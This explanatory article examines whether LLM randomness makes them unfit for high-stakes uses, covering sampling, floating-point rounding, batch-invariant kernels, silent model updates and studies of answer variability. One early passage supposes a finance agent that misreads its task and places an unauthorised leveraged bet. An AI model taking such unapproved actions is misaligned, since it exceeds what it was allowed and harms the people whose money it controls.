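# Are probabilistic language models too unreliable for high-stakes AI, and would deterministic design fix it?

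## The argument and its terms

Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software around the network uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

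Companies also set LLMs up as agents: the model carries out a task in many steps and uses tools such as a browser, a database or code. An agent can spend money or delete files, where a plain chatbot only produces text. That sharpens an older complaint, that a technology which works by drawing lots has no business at the core of anything where mistakes are very costly. Spelled out in steps that a reader can test one at a time, the argument runs like this:

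1. An LLM draws its output from probabilities.
2. Its errors therefore come unpredictably.
3. No engineering method puts a bound on those errors.
4. High-stakes uses need such a bound.
5. So LLMs should not be the core technology of high-stakes AI.
6. Determinism (the same input always giving the same output) should be the central goal of its design.

Anyone can examine how LLMs work to check whether they draw their output from probabilities. The claim that no method bounds their errors is about current engineering, so one working method would refute it. How tight the bound must be depends on the use. The "therefore" in step 2 marks an inference. Step 6 also makes an inference when it introduces determinism, and it relies on the unstated assumption that determinism would supply the bound LLMs lack.

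A high-stakes use is one in which an error can injure or kill people, or do damage that nobody can undo. For medicine, *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of a model stating that insulin is effective against severe hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar. Insulin lowers blood sugar further. A false statement that a model presents as fact, like this one, is called a hallucination. For finance, Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, asks readers to imagine an agent told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, places an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses the money. In aviation, flight software is already required to respond deterministically, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For weapons, Cummings, in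 *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, cites a partnership between the defence company Anduril and OpenAI to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats".

### Who argues this

The clearest short statement of the argument is *An AI Odyssey, Part 1*, an essay subtitled "Correctness Conundrum" on the blog of the applied mathematician John D. Cook. It starts with a conversation about AI agents in financial management, which can greatly raise productivity but come with no guarantee of correctness. It then compares AI with Six Sigma and the Pentium division bug. Six Sigma is a manufacturing discipline whose usual target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The Pentium bug was a flaw in a 1990s Intel processor that made the results of certain divisions slightly wrong. Those errors were dangerous because they were silent, but engineers could define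 them exactly. According to the essay, the mistakes of AI models are "much harder to bound" because the models work with probabilities.

The comparison with Six Sigma supports only part of the argument, because Six Sigma is a standard for bounded error and does not require determinism. Factories are not deterministic, since tools wear and materials vary. Six Sigma allows some variation but limits how often a bad part results. The essay calls for AI systems whose behaviour people can bound, verify or certify to the level each field needs, and for care in using the tools until then. It never calls for determinism, so it supports steps 1 to 4 but stops short of step 6.

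Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, goes as far as step 5. Cummings calls for a ban on generative AI in the control of any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, and extends the point to every safety-critical system. Cummings also proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and a new science of testing and certification, with physical test ranges. Determinism is part of the diagnosis but not a proposed remedy. Cummings charts AI systems by how non-deterministic they are and by how badly a failure could hurt people, and places the use of generative AI in weapons at the extreme of both. The chart relies on a division of AI into symbolic AI, which follows written rules and is deterministic, and neural networks, which Cummings says give different outputs every time, even on the same input. The claim about neural networks is wrong. Joshi, Aggarwal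 and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, explain that a trained model is a fixed function from a text to a set of probabilities. With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would always give the same output for the same input. Outputs vary because software draws at random from the probabilities and because the hardware introduces small numerical differences.

Explicit calls for determinism come mostly from people who build or sell software. Taylor, co-founder of the AI vendor Rainbird, argues that the probabilistic nature of LLMs makes them unsuitable for tasks that require "deterministic, explainable decision-making". Taylor's commercial interest is a reason to check the claim, but not to dismiss it. Stack Overflow's *Reliability for unreliable LLMs* gives programmers the milder advice to add as much determinism to an AI workflow as they can. *SafeRun* (2026) uses the term "determinism-critical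 domains" and gives the modest example of training plans for runners, where the load must stay within physiological limits. Its LLM only translates the runner's request, and a conventional solver makes the plan.

Others agree that probabilistic models are unreliable but propose a different solution. In *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, Shoham (2025), a co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, writes that unreliability is inherent in probabilistic answers and that LLMs will never do arithmetic as reliably as a 1970s pocket calculator. Shoham would keep the LLM and surround it with calculators, search and ordinary code. *Assured autonomy* (2025) emphasizes step 4, stating that "plausibility does not substitute for assurance" where the acceptable failure rate is effectively zero.

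Opponents attack different steps of the argument. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a blog post about programming with LLMs, argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable components. If that works here, step 5 does not follow from step 2. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) challenges step 3 using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for certifying that a system meets its requirements. Joshi and colleagues reject step 6 outright. They argue that forcing a model to give one fixed answer per question hides its uncertainty and its rare dangerous outputs, so a deterministic system can look safer in tests than it is.

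### Words that the argument runs together

Much of the argument's pull comes from treating several properties as one.

**Determinism** means that the same input, settings and starting state always give the same output. In the strictest form, bitwise determinism, every computed number agrees down to the last bit. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, stresses that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines inputs and behaviour. For example, a chatbot's server processes many people's requests together. Joshi and colleagues note that the server could be deterministic if its input is defined as the whole batch, but a single user, who knows only one of the requests, still sees the answers change.

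**Consistency** is how similar a system's results are across repeated runs of the same task. A system that words its answer differently each time but always reaches the same result is consistent without being deterministic. An agent that fails on every attempt also scores perfectly on consistency. Researchers therefore often report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. For an agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt, pass@2 is 75% and pass^2 is 25%.

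**Robustness** is how little the results change when the input or the surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Determinism does not guarantee it. A deterministic system could handle "cancel my subscription" correctly every time and "end my plan" wrongly every time. Russinovich and colleagues describe how failures caused by randomness and failures caused by wording can look identical from outside. A model might produce a fact correctly in 99% of random draws and miss it in 1%. Or, with no randomness involved, it might produce the fact for 99% of the plausible ways of asking and miss it for 1%. Users see one failure in a hundred in both cases, but removing the randomness helps only in the first.

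**Correctness** requires a specification, an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. Division has one, but a good summary of a patient's history hardly does. When a specification exists, formal verification can sometimes provide a mathematical proof, checked by a program, that the system meets it.

**Predictability** is the most ambiguous of these terms because it can refer to single outputs or to failures in general. Anyone can forecast the share of sixes in ten thousand rolls of a die, even though nobody can forecast a single roll. The argument depends on the second meaning, that nobody can foresee how often, where and how badly the system will fail, although step 2 sounds obvious under the first. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Abstention is declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too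 low. A well-calibrated system that abstains at the right moments could vary in its wording and still fail in foreseeable ways.

**Reliability** means doing the required task consistently and robustly, with failures that are foreseeable and limited in severity. Official definitions differ in a way that affects the dispute. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as an item's ability to do what is required of it without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. Engineers routinely express such an ability as a probability, so a probabilistic system can meet this definition. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This definition requires consistency, so anyone who starts from it has already assumed part of step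 6.

**Assurance** is the evidence and argument that justify trusting a system for a stated use. A system may be reliable but lack assurance because nobody has collected the evidence. Steps 3 and 4 are about assurance, so both could hold even if LLMs made very few errors, as long as nobody could show this in advance.

### Four machines

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a new, faster method of division. At each step, the chip looked up the next digit of the result in a table of 2,048 cells. Five cells that should have held the digit 2 held 0, and when a division used one of them, later steps could not correct the error. Intel blamed a faulty script, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the wrong entries to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. The chip was deterministic but still gave wrong answers. For 4195835 divided by 3145727, a flawed Pentium returned 1.333739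 instead of 1.33382045, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's.

That repeatability made the bug easier to test for. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who brought it to public attention, got the same kind of wrong answer on three Pentiums and the right one on older machines, and Nicely (2011) could tell owners to test a chip with a single division. If the chip had erred at random, one correct answer would not have shown that it was free of the bug.

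It did not make the errors foreseeable, though. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, shows that a calculation can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, which made the fault hard to find by testing. Edelman also proved that for numbers between 1 and 2, the result was never off by more than 0.00005. The errors were precisely definable, as the essay on Cook's blog says, but only after an engineer, Tim Coe, had worked out the chip's method from its wrong answers. Even then, Edelman thought that evaluating the risk to users might be infeasible. Intel's figure of one error in 9 billion assumed random numbers, but the numbers people divide are not random. Coe found that the divisors most at risk were slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, where rounding in an ordinary calculation can leave a value. Intel's figure is about 30,000 times lower than the Six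 Sigma target, but replacing the chips still cost the company $475 million.

The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, is the opposite case. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d with d odd, and picks a random whole number a between 2 and n − 2. It computes the remainder of a^d on division by n, then squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, the resulting sequence must begin with 1 or contain n − 1. If it does neither, n is certainly composite (not prime). A theorem guarantees that at most a quarter of the possible choices of a let a composite number pass. After k rounds with independent choices, a composite number therefore passes as prime with probability at most 4^-k. For k = 20 that is about one in a trillion, and the bound holds for every n, including one that an adversary has chosen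 to fool the test.

Trial division tests whether n is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. It is deterministic and always right, but far too slow for numbers with hundreds of digits. A coin toss can also give an answer, but one that has no connection to whether n is prime.

| Procedure | Same input, same output? | How often it is wrong | Is there a limit anyone can state beforehand? |
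|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed Pentium | Yes | About 1 in 9 billion random divisions; every time on the affected ones | Not until people had found the fault |
| Miller–Rabin, 20 rounds | Not guaranteed | At most about 1 in a trillion, for any number | Yes, by theorem |
| Trial division, correctly programmed | Yes | Never | Yes, by proof |
| Coin toss | No | Half the time | Yes, exactly one half |

An error rate must be low as well as known, as the coin example shows. Miller–Rabin's bound does not carry over to LLMs, because it rests on a theorem about whole numbers and on independent rounds, and nobody has such a theorem for a model's answers about drug doses. LLM errors may well turn out to be unpredictable, but random draws alone do not establish this, since Miller–Rabin makes random draws too. The definition of determinism does not require a system to be correct or to have a known error rate.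 Steps 2 and 6 therefore do not follow from the meanings of the words, and anyone who asserts them needs evidence from actual systems.

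## How a language model gives different answers to the same prompt

An LLM's answers to the same prompt can vary because of deliberate random draws, rounding in the hardware, or changes that companies make to their services. Whether engineers can remove the variation depends on its cause.

### One step of generation

The network first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. At temperature T, the token with score s_i gets the probability

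p_i = e^(s_i/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + e^(s_2/T) + … + e^(s_N/T))

where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are in the running: "Canberra" with a score of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "Melbourne" with 0. The probabilities then depend on the temperature as follows:

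| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking stays the same at every temperature. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and decodes greedily.

At any other temperature, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 selects "Canberra", one between 0.665 and 0.910 selects "Sydney", and anything higher selects "Melbourne". A draw of 0.70 gives the false answer "Sydney" at temperature 1 and the correct answer "Canberra" at temperature 0.5. The selected token, even if wrong, becomes part of the input to every later step. Many services also shorten the list of possible tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose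 combined probability reaches p.

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same series, so the draws are not strictly random. Anyone who fixes the seed should get the same answer word for word, even at a high temperature. The randomness is a design choice, and whoever runs the model can replay it or switch it off.

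Customers of a hosted model have less control. They send requests through an API, the interface a company offers to other people's programs, and have to trust the company to use their seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers re-sent identical requests with the same seed at temperature 1. None of the four repeats from the hosted model matched the original, while all 34 repeats on a server the researchers controlled did. Four repeats are very few, and the hosted service may have discarded the seed.

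### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding needs no random numbers, but its answers still vary because of the way computers add.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The processor rounds the result of each addition to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

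LLMs commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027.

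Each score in an LLM is the result of many additions. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that do them split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type and number of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues also blame parallel threads on the chip, which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines disputes this explanation for LLMs. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. They say the main cause is server load, because the number of requests a server processes together changes how it splits the sums. Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs more slowly.

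Most rounding differences have no effect on the text. If the leading token has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, no plausible rounding error will reverse their order. But suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499. Greedy decoding picks the first, but if a different order of addition moves 0.001 from the first token to the second, it picks the second instead. The network then computes later scores from a different text, so those scores can differ by far more than any rounding error, and the two answers may never match again.

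Probability shifts of 0.001 are ordinary. Yuan and colleagues found that, in BF16, the leading token's probability varied across hardware setups with a standard deviation of about 0.002 to 0.006. In one case they report, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

Greedy decoding is more fragile than sampling at such a tie. With a fixed seed, moving the boundary between two tokens by 0.001 changes the sampled token in about one draw in a thousand. Greedy decoding switches tokens every time if the same shift reverses which one is more likely. But sampling runs its small risk at every uncertain token.

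Thinking Machines also showed how a flip affects a longer text. Its engineers asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true.

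### Where the probabilities move

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examines the probabilities instead of the finished text. The researchers ran four models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei chip. They ran the test questions alongside other, randomly chosen questions, as would happen on a busy server. They repeated each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities up to the token where the texts first diverged.

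Most probabilities barely changed. The variation was large only for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and it was similar on every model and chip. Model size also made little difference in a further test of four versions of Google's Gemma 3, the largest of which had over 40 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Probabilities near 0 and 1 varied less than those in the middle because softmax flattens out at both ends, even though the underlying scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. With only two possible tokens, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p × (1 − p) × d. If d is 0.02, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.005, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.0002.

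Some models therefore give less stable answers mainly because they face more open choices or write longer texts, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show, without repeated runs, how easily an answer might change, but they tested only small models on single GPUs. They also found more variation when the server handled more requests at once, while Yuan and colleagues found less. The two teams may have measured different things, since Yuan and colleagues were comparing different GPU setups.

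### From a changed token to a changed answer

A flipped token may change only the wording of an answer. Even if it changes the answer itself, the model's overall accuracy can stay the same. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues show how much the effects on wording, answers and accuracy can differ.

In one study, researchers ran four models with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Each model ran in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of problems processed together). The most striking result came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups,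 and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, both figures fell to zero.

The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's answers diverged at some point on 99.6% of the problems, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

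Scores varied most for the reasoning models, whereas the two ordinary models had standard deviations below 2 points on AIME in BF16. One reason is that reasoning models write longer answers, and every additional token is another chance of a flip. If one token in a thousand flipped, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would stay identical about 82% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer only about once in 22,000 attempts. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often have very similar probabilities in reasoning models. A flip near the beginning can then change all the reasoning that follows.

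Averaging accuracy over several randomly sampled answers gave a steadier score than a single greedy run at temperature zero. When the team sampled 16 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

In older models that companies host, the text can also vary while the answer stays the same. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On questions about humorous misspellings of band and film titles, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce the same text in all ten for any of them. Accuracy was less stable on some tasks,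 where the best and worst runs differed by up to 15 points. The worst case was college mathematics, where Mixtral-8x7B got 75% of the questions right in at least one run (pass@10) but only 3% right in all ten (pass^10).

Atil and colleagues could not see inside the hosted services, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026) reports a similar contrast in 4,104 experiments with eight models. At temperature zero with fixed seeds, hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, while locally run models did so 95.6% of the time.

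### What varies in current models

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, meaning seven models that were each available through two services. The task was to judge from public documents whether a blood glucose meter met a requirement, and to quote the evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve of the deployments changed their verdict on at least one prompt. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave differing results within the first day for five of the deployments:

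| Model and service | Full text | Passages cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 70 | 25 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 70 | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 70 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 31 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 14 | 0 | 0 |

One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 judged this requirement "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" verdicts cited the same document but relied on different studies in it, so the evidence a reviewer would check depended on the run.

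Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic alternative, and the study did not measure which verdicts were correct. Five runs are also too few to show that a deployment is stable, even when their results match. Still, the variation is hard to explain as differences in phrasing alone.

They also complicate the finding that reasoning models are the least stable. Suzuki could turn the reasoning down in eight of the deployments, and in seven of those the verdict then changed on more prompts. These services were sampling at their default settings, not decoding greedily, so the results are only loosely comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that long chains of reasoning vary in wording but often reach the same conclusion.

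Lower temperatures reduce variety but seem to do little for accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared agents on 20 questions, with five runs each. At temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same sequence of actions in all five runs. At 0.7, it took an average of 1.7 different sequences per question. It was right 85% of the time at both settings. *HalluHard* (2026), a difficult test of hallucination in longer conversations, found that Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1.

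*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, running each problem five times and requesting temperature zero. On a consistency scale where 1 means the same answer in all five runs, the models averaged about 0.87, but they solved only 58.7% of the problems in their original form.

### Changes outside the model's arithmetic

A customer may also get a different answer because the company has changed the system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title term for changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. The company might retrain the model, edit its hidden instructions, adjust a safety filter or send requests to a different model. Neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed protects against these changes.

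Model names add to the confusion because many are aliases that the company can point to a newer version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in use from May 2024 but replaced the model behind it several times. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers in their sample offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently referred to.

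The effect on accuracy can be large. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A test that lasts only one day can miss smaller shifts. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five of each day's runs for every prompt. But the verdict changed from the first day to the second on one prompt through one Google service and on two prompts through the other. The model's name had not changed, and Suzuki could not establish the cause.

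The standard advice to set the temperature to zero no longer works for many leading models. In Suzuki's tests, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 all rejected the setting. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores any temperature developers choose. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of updates to developer documentation, dates this change to July 2026. Customers cannot switch off the random draw in the hosted versions of these models, although the design of an LLM does not require one.

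## Making a model repeat itself exactly, and what that costs

Anyone who runs a model can make its random draws repeatable by fixing the seed. The rounding differences are harder to remove because they come from how a server shares its GPUs among many users.

### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

An LLM first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then produces its answer one token per pass through the network, a stage called decode. Decoding for one user at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, so servers batch dozens or hundreds of requests and compute the next token for all of them in a single pass. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so its size can change from one token to the next.

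*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show how batch size affects the arithmetic. Suppose a GPU has two processors and must add a, b, c and d for one request. If no other request is waiting, the software splits the sum to keep both processors busy. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each processor two whole sums, which it adds from left to right as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly.

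In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) varied the other requests in a batch and found that their number could change a given request's results, but their text never did.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. It is batch-invariant if it produces exactly the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. Engineers at Thinking Machines had received 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests about Richard Feynman. When they replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones and repeated the experiment, all 1,000 texts were identical.

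Only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the network weighs the earlier tokens) needed new kernels, because only these operations add up long lists of numbers. For matrix multiplication, the engineers divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention was harder because the text keeps growing. Standard software splits the existing text into as many equal parts as it takes to keep the GPU busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The new kernel instead fixes the size of each part, so that the order of the additions depends only on the text. The same 1,000 tokens become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

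The engineers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by having it write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a deterministic version with better attention code took 42 seconds. The improved version still took 62% longer than the standard software, though the engineers had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

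The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running LLMs on servers, added these kernels the same month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Its main rival, vLLM, also gained a batch-invariant mode. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote its own kernels, and its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as "minimal". Measurements of the modes in vLLM and SGLang have found much higher overhead.

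### Cheaper ways to get the same bits

The kernels in these modes apply to a whole batch, so one request for a deterministic answer slows every request in the batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this on SGLang in *LLM-42*. Ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh raised the total to 931. But when the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the total fell by 56%, to about 415.

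Their own system, LLM-42, lets the fast kernels run and checks the result afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with the standard kernels.
2. It recomputes them in one pass of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the recomputed token at that point, throws away the rest and carries on from there.

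The server also replaces the stored intermediate results for these tokens with the recomputed ones. Otherwise, a tiny numerical difference could remain after the check and change a later token. Every check yields at least one valid token, so generation always advances.

The method depends on flips being rare, and in one test more than half of the requests needed no correction. Checking more tokens at a time takes less work per token but wastes more when a check fails. The server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46.4% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass. With one deterministic request among eleven, it produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than with no deterministic requests.

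Zhao and colleagues, who work at Tencent and two Chinese universities, avoid both new kernels and later checks. They distinguish two properties. Write F_n(X)_i for the result that a kernel gives to the request in place i of a batch X of n requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if

F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j whenever x_i = x′_j,

for all batch sizes n and m and all places i and j. It is position-invariant if reordering the batch only reorders the results, so that F_n(PX) = P F_n(X) for every reordering P. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant but are position-invariant. A request therefore gets the same bits from them in any place, as long as the batch size stays the same.

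The CoRun system runs each prompt through prefill alone and fixes every decode batch at 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens. It also ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, so answers repeat even at temperatures above zero. It uses slower settings for a few operations whose results depend on a request's position in the batch.

In the CoRun tests, batch-invariant kernels cut throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, by up to 74%. One decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gains were smallest on realistic traffic, where a few long answers outlasted the rest and left most of the batch's 256 places empty. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than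 the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places, so it suits large overnight jobs better than a chatbot with few users.

The test of CoRun's determinism used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. Comparing words alone could miss differences in answers that short, since the texts about Feynman did not diverge until the 103rd token. But the test also compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can reveal a rounding difference long before any word changes.

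When every request must be deterministic, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their offline tests, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and the batch-invariant mode. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens on a model of similar size but 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. A rounding difference can send a token through different parts, and the results then diverge much further.

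Two systems from November 2026 make a model repeat itself exactly with almost no added running time under good conditions. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) protects only the requests that need exact repeatability, by giving each a fixed place and a fixed width in a batch of fixed size. It took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard software library, and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

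Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the server picks a different kernel, or different settings for it, when the batch changes. Detent fixes those choices in advance and tunes them to the expected traffic. Each token then took 4% to 17% longer than with the standard software, whereas the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Settings tuned for one kind of traffic took up to 4.17 times as long on another kind as the right settings did.

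Overhead this small is a weak objection to making determinism a design goal, so the case for it depends on the benefits. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, a change in server load alone altered standard SGLang's answers to 33 problems with one model and 16 with another. With Detent's settings held fixed, no answer changed with the load. However, its accuracy was about the same as standard SGLang's, between 93% and 95% in every run.

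### What counts as deterministic

Other things vary on a server besides the batch. The server may read a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vosti* that nobody had formally defined what determinism requires of the whole system, and they propose a definition.

The definition assumes a fixed configuration, which includes the model, the number formats and everything else about the hardware and software that can affect the numbers. Each request's output is treated as a series of pairs (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the exact bits of the scores for all possible tokens and y is the token chosen. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws always produce series that match up to the end of the shorter one, regardless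 of when the requests arrive or what other traffic the system is handling.

This definition is stricter than requiring the same text, because most differences in the scores never change a token. It also doesn't require a reply, so a server that never replied would meet it.

Qin and colleagues then tested the existing deterministic modes against it. They varied the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt, and the reuse of stored results. They also compared the scores computed while the model was writing a text with those computed when it read the finished text back. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, both engines failed in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched to the last bit:

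| Engine and mode | Different batches | Different piece sizes | Writing against reading | Reused results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

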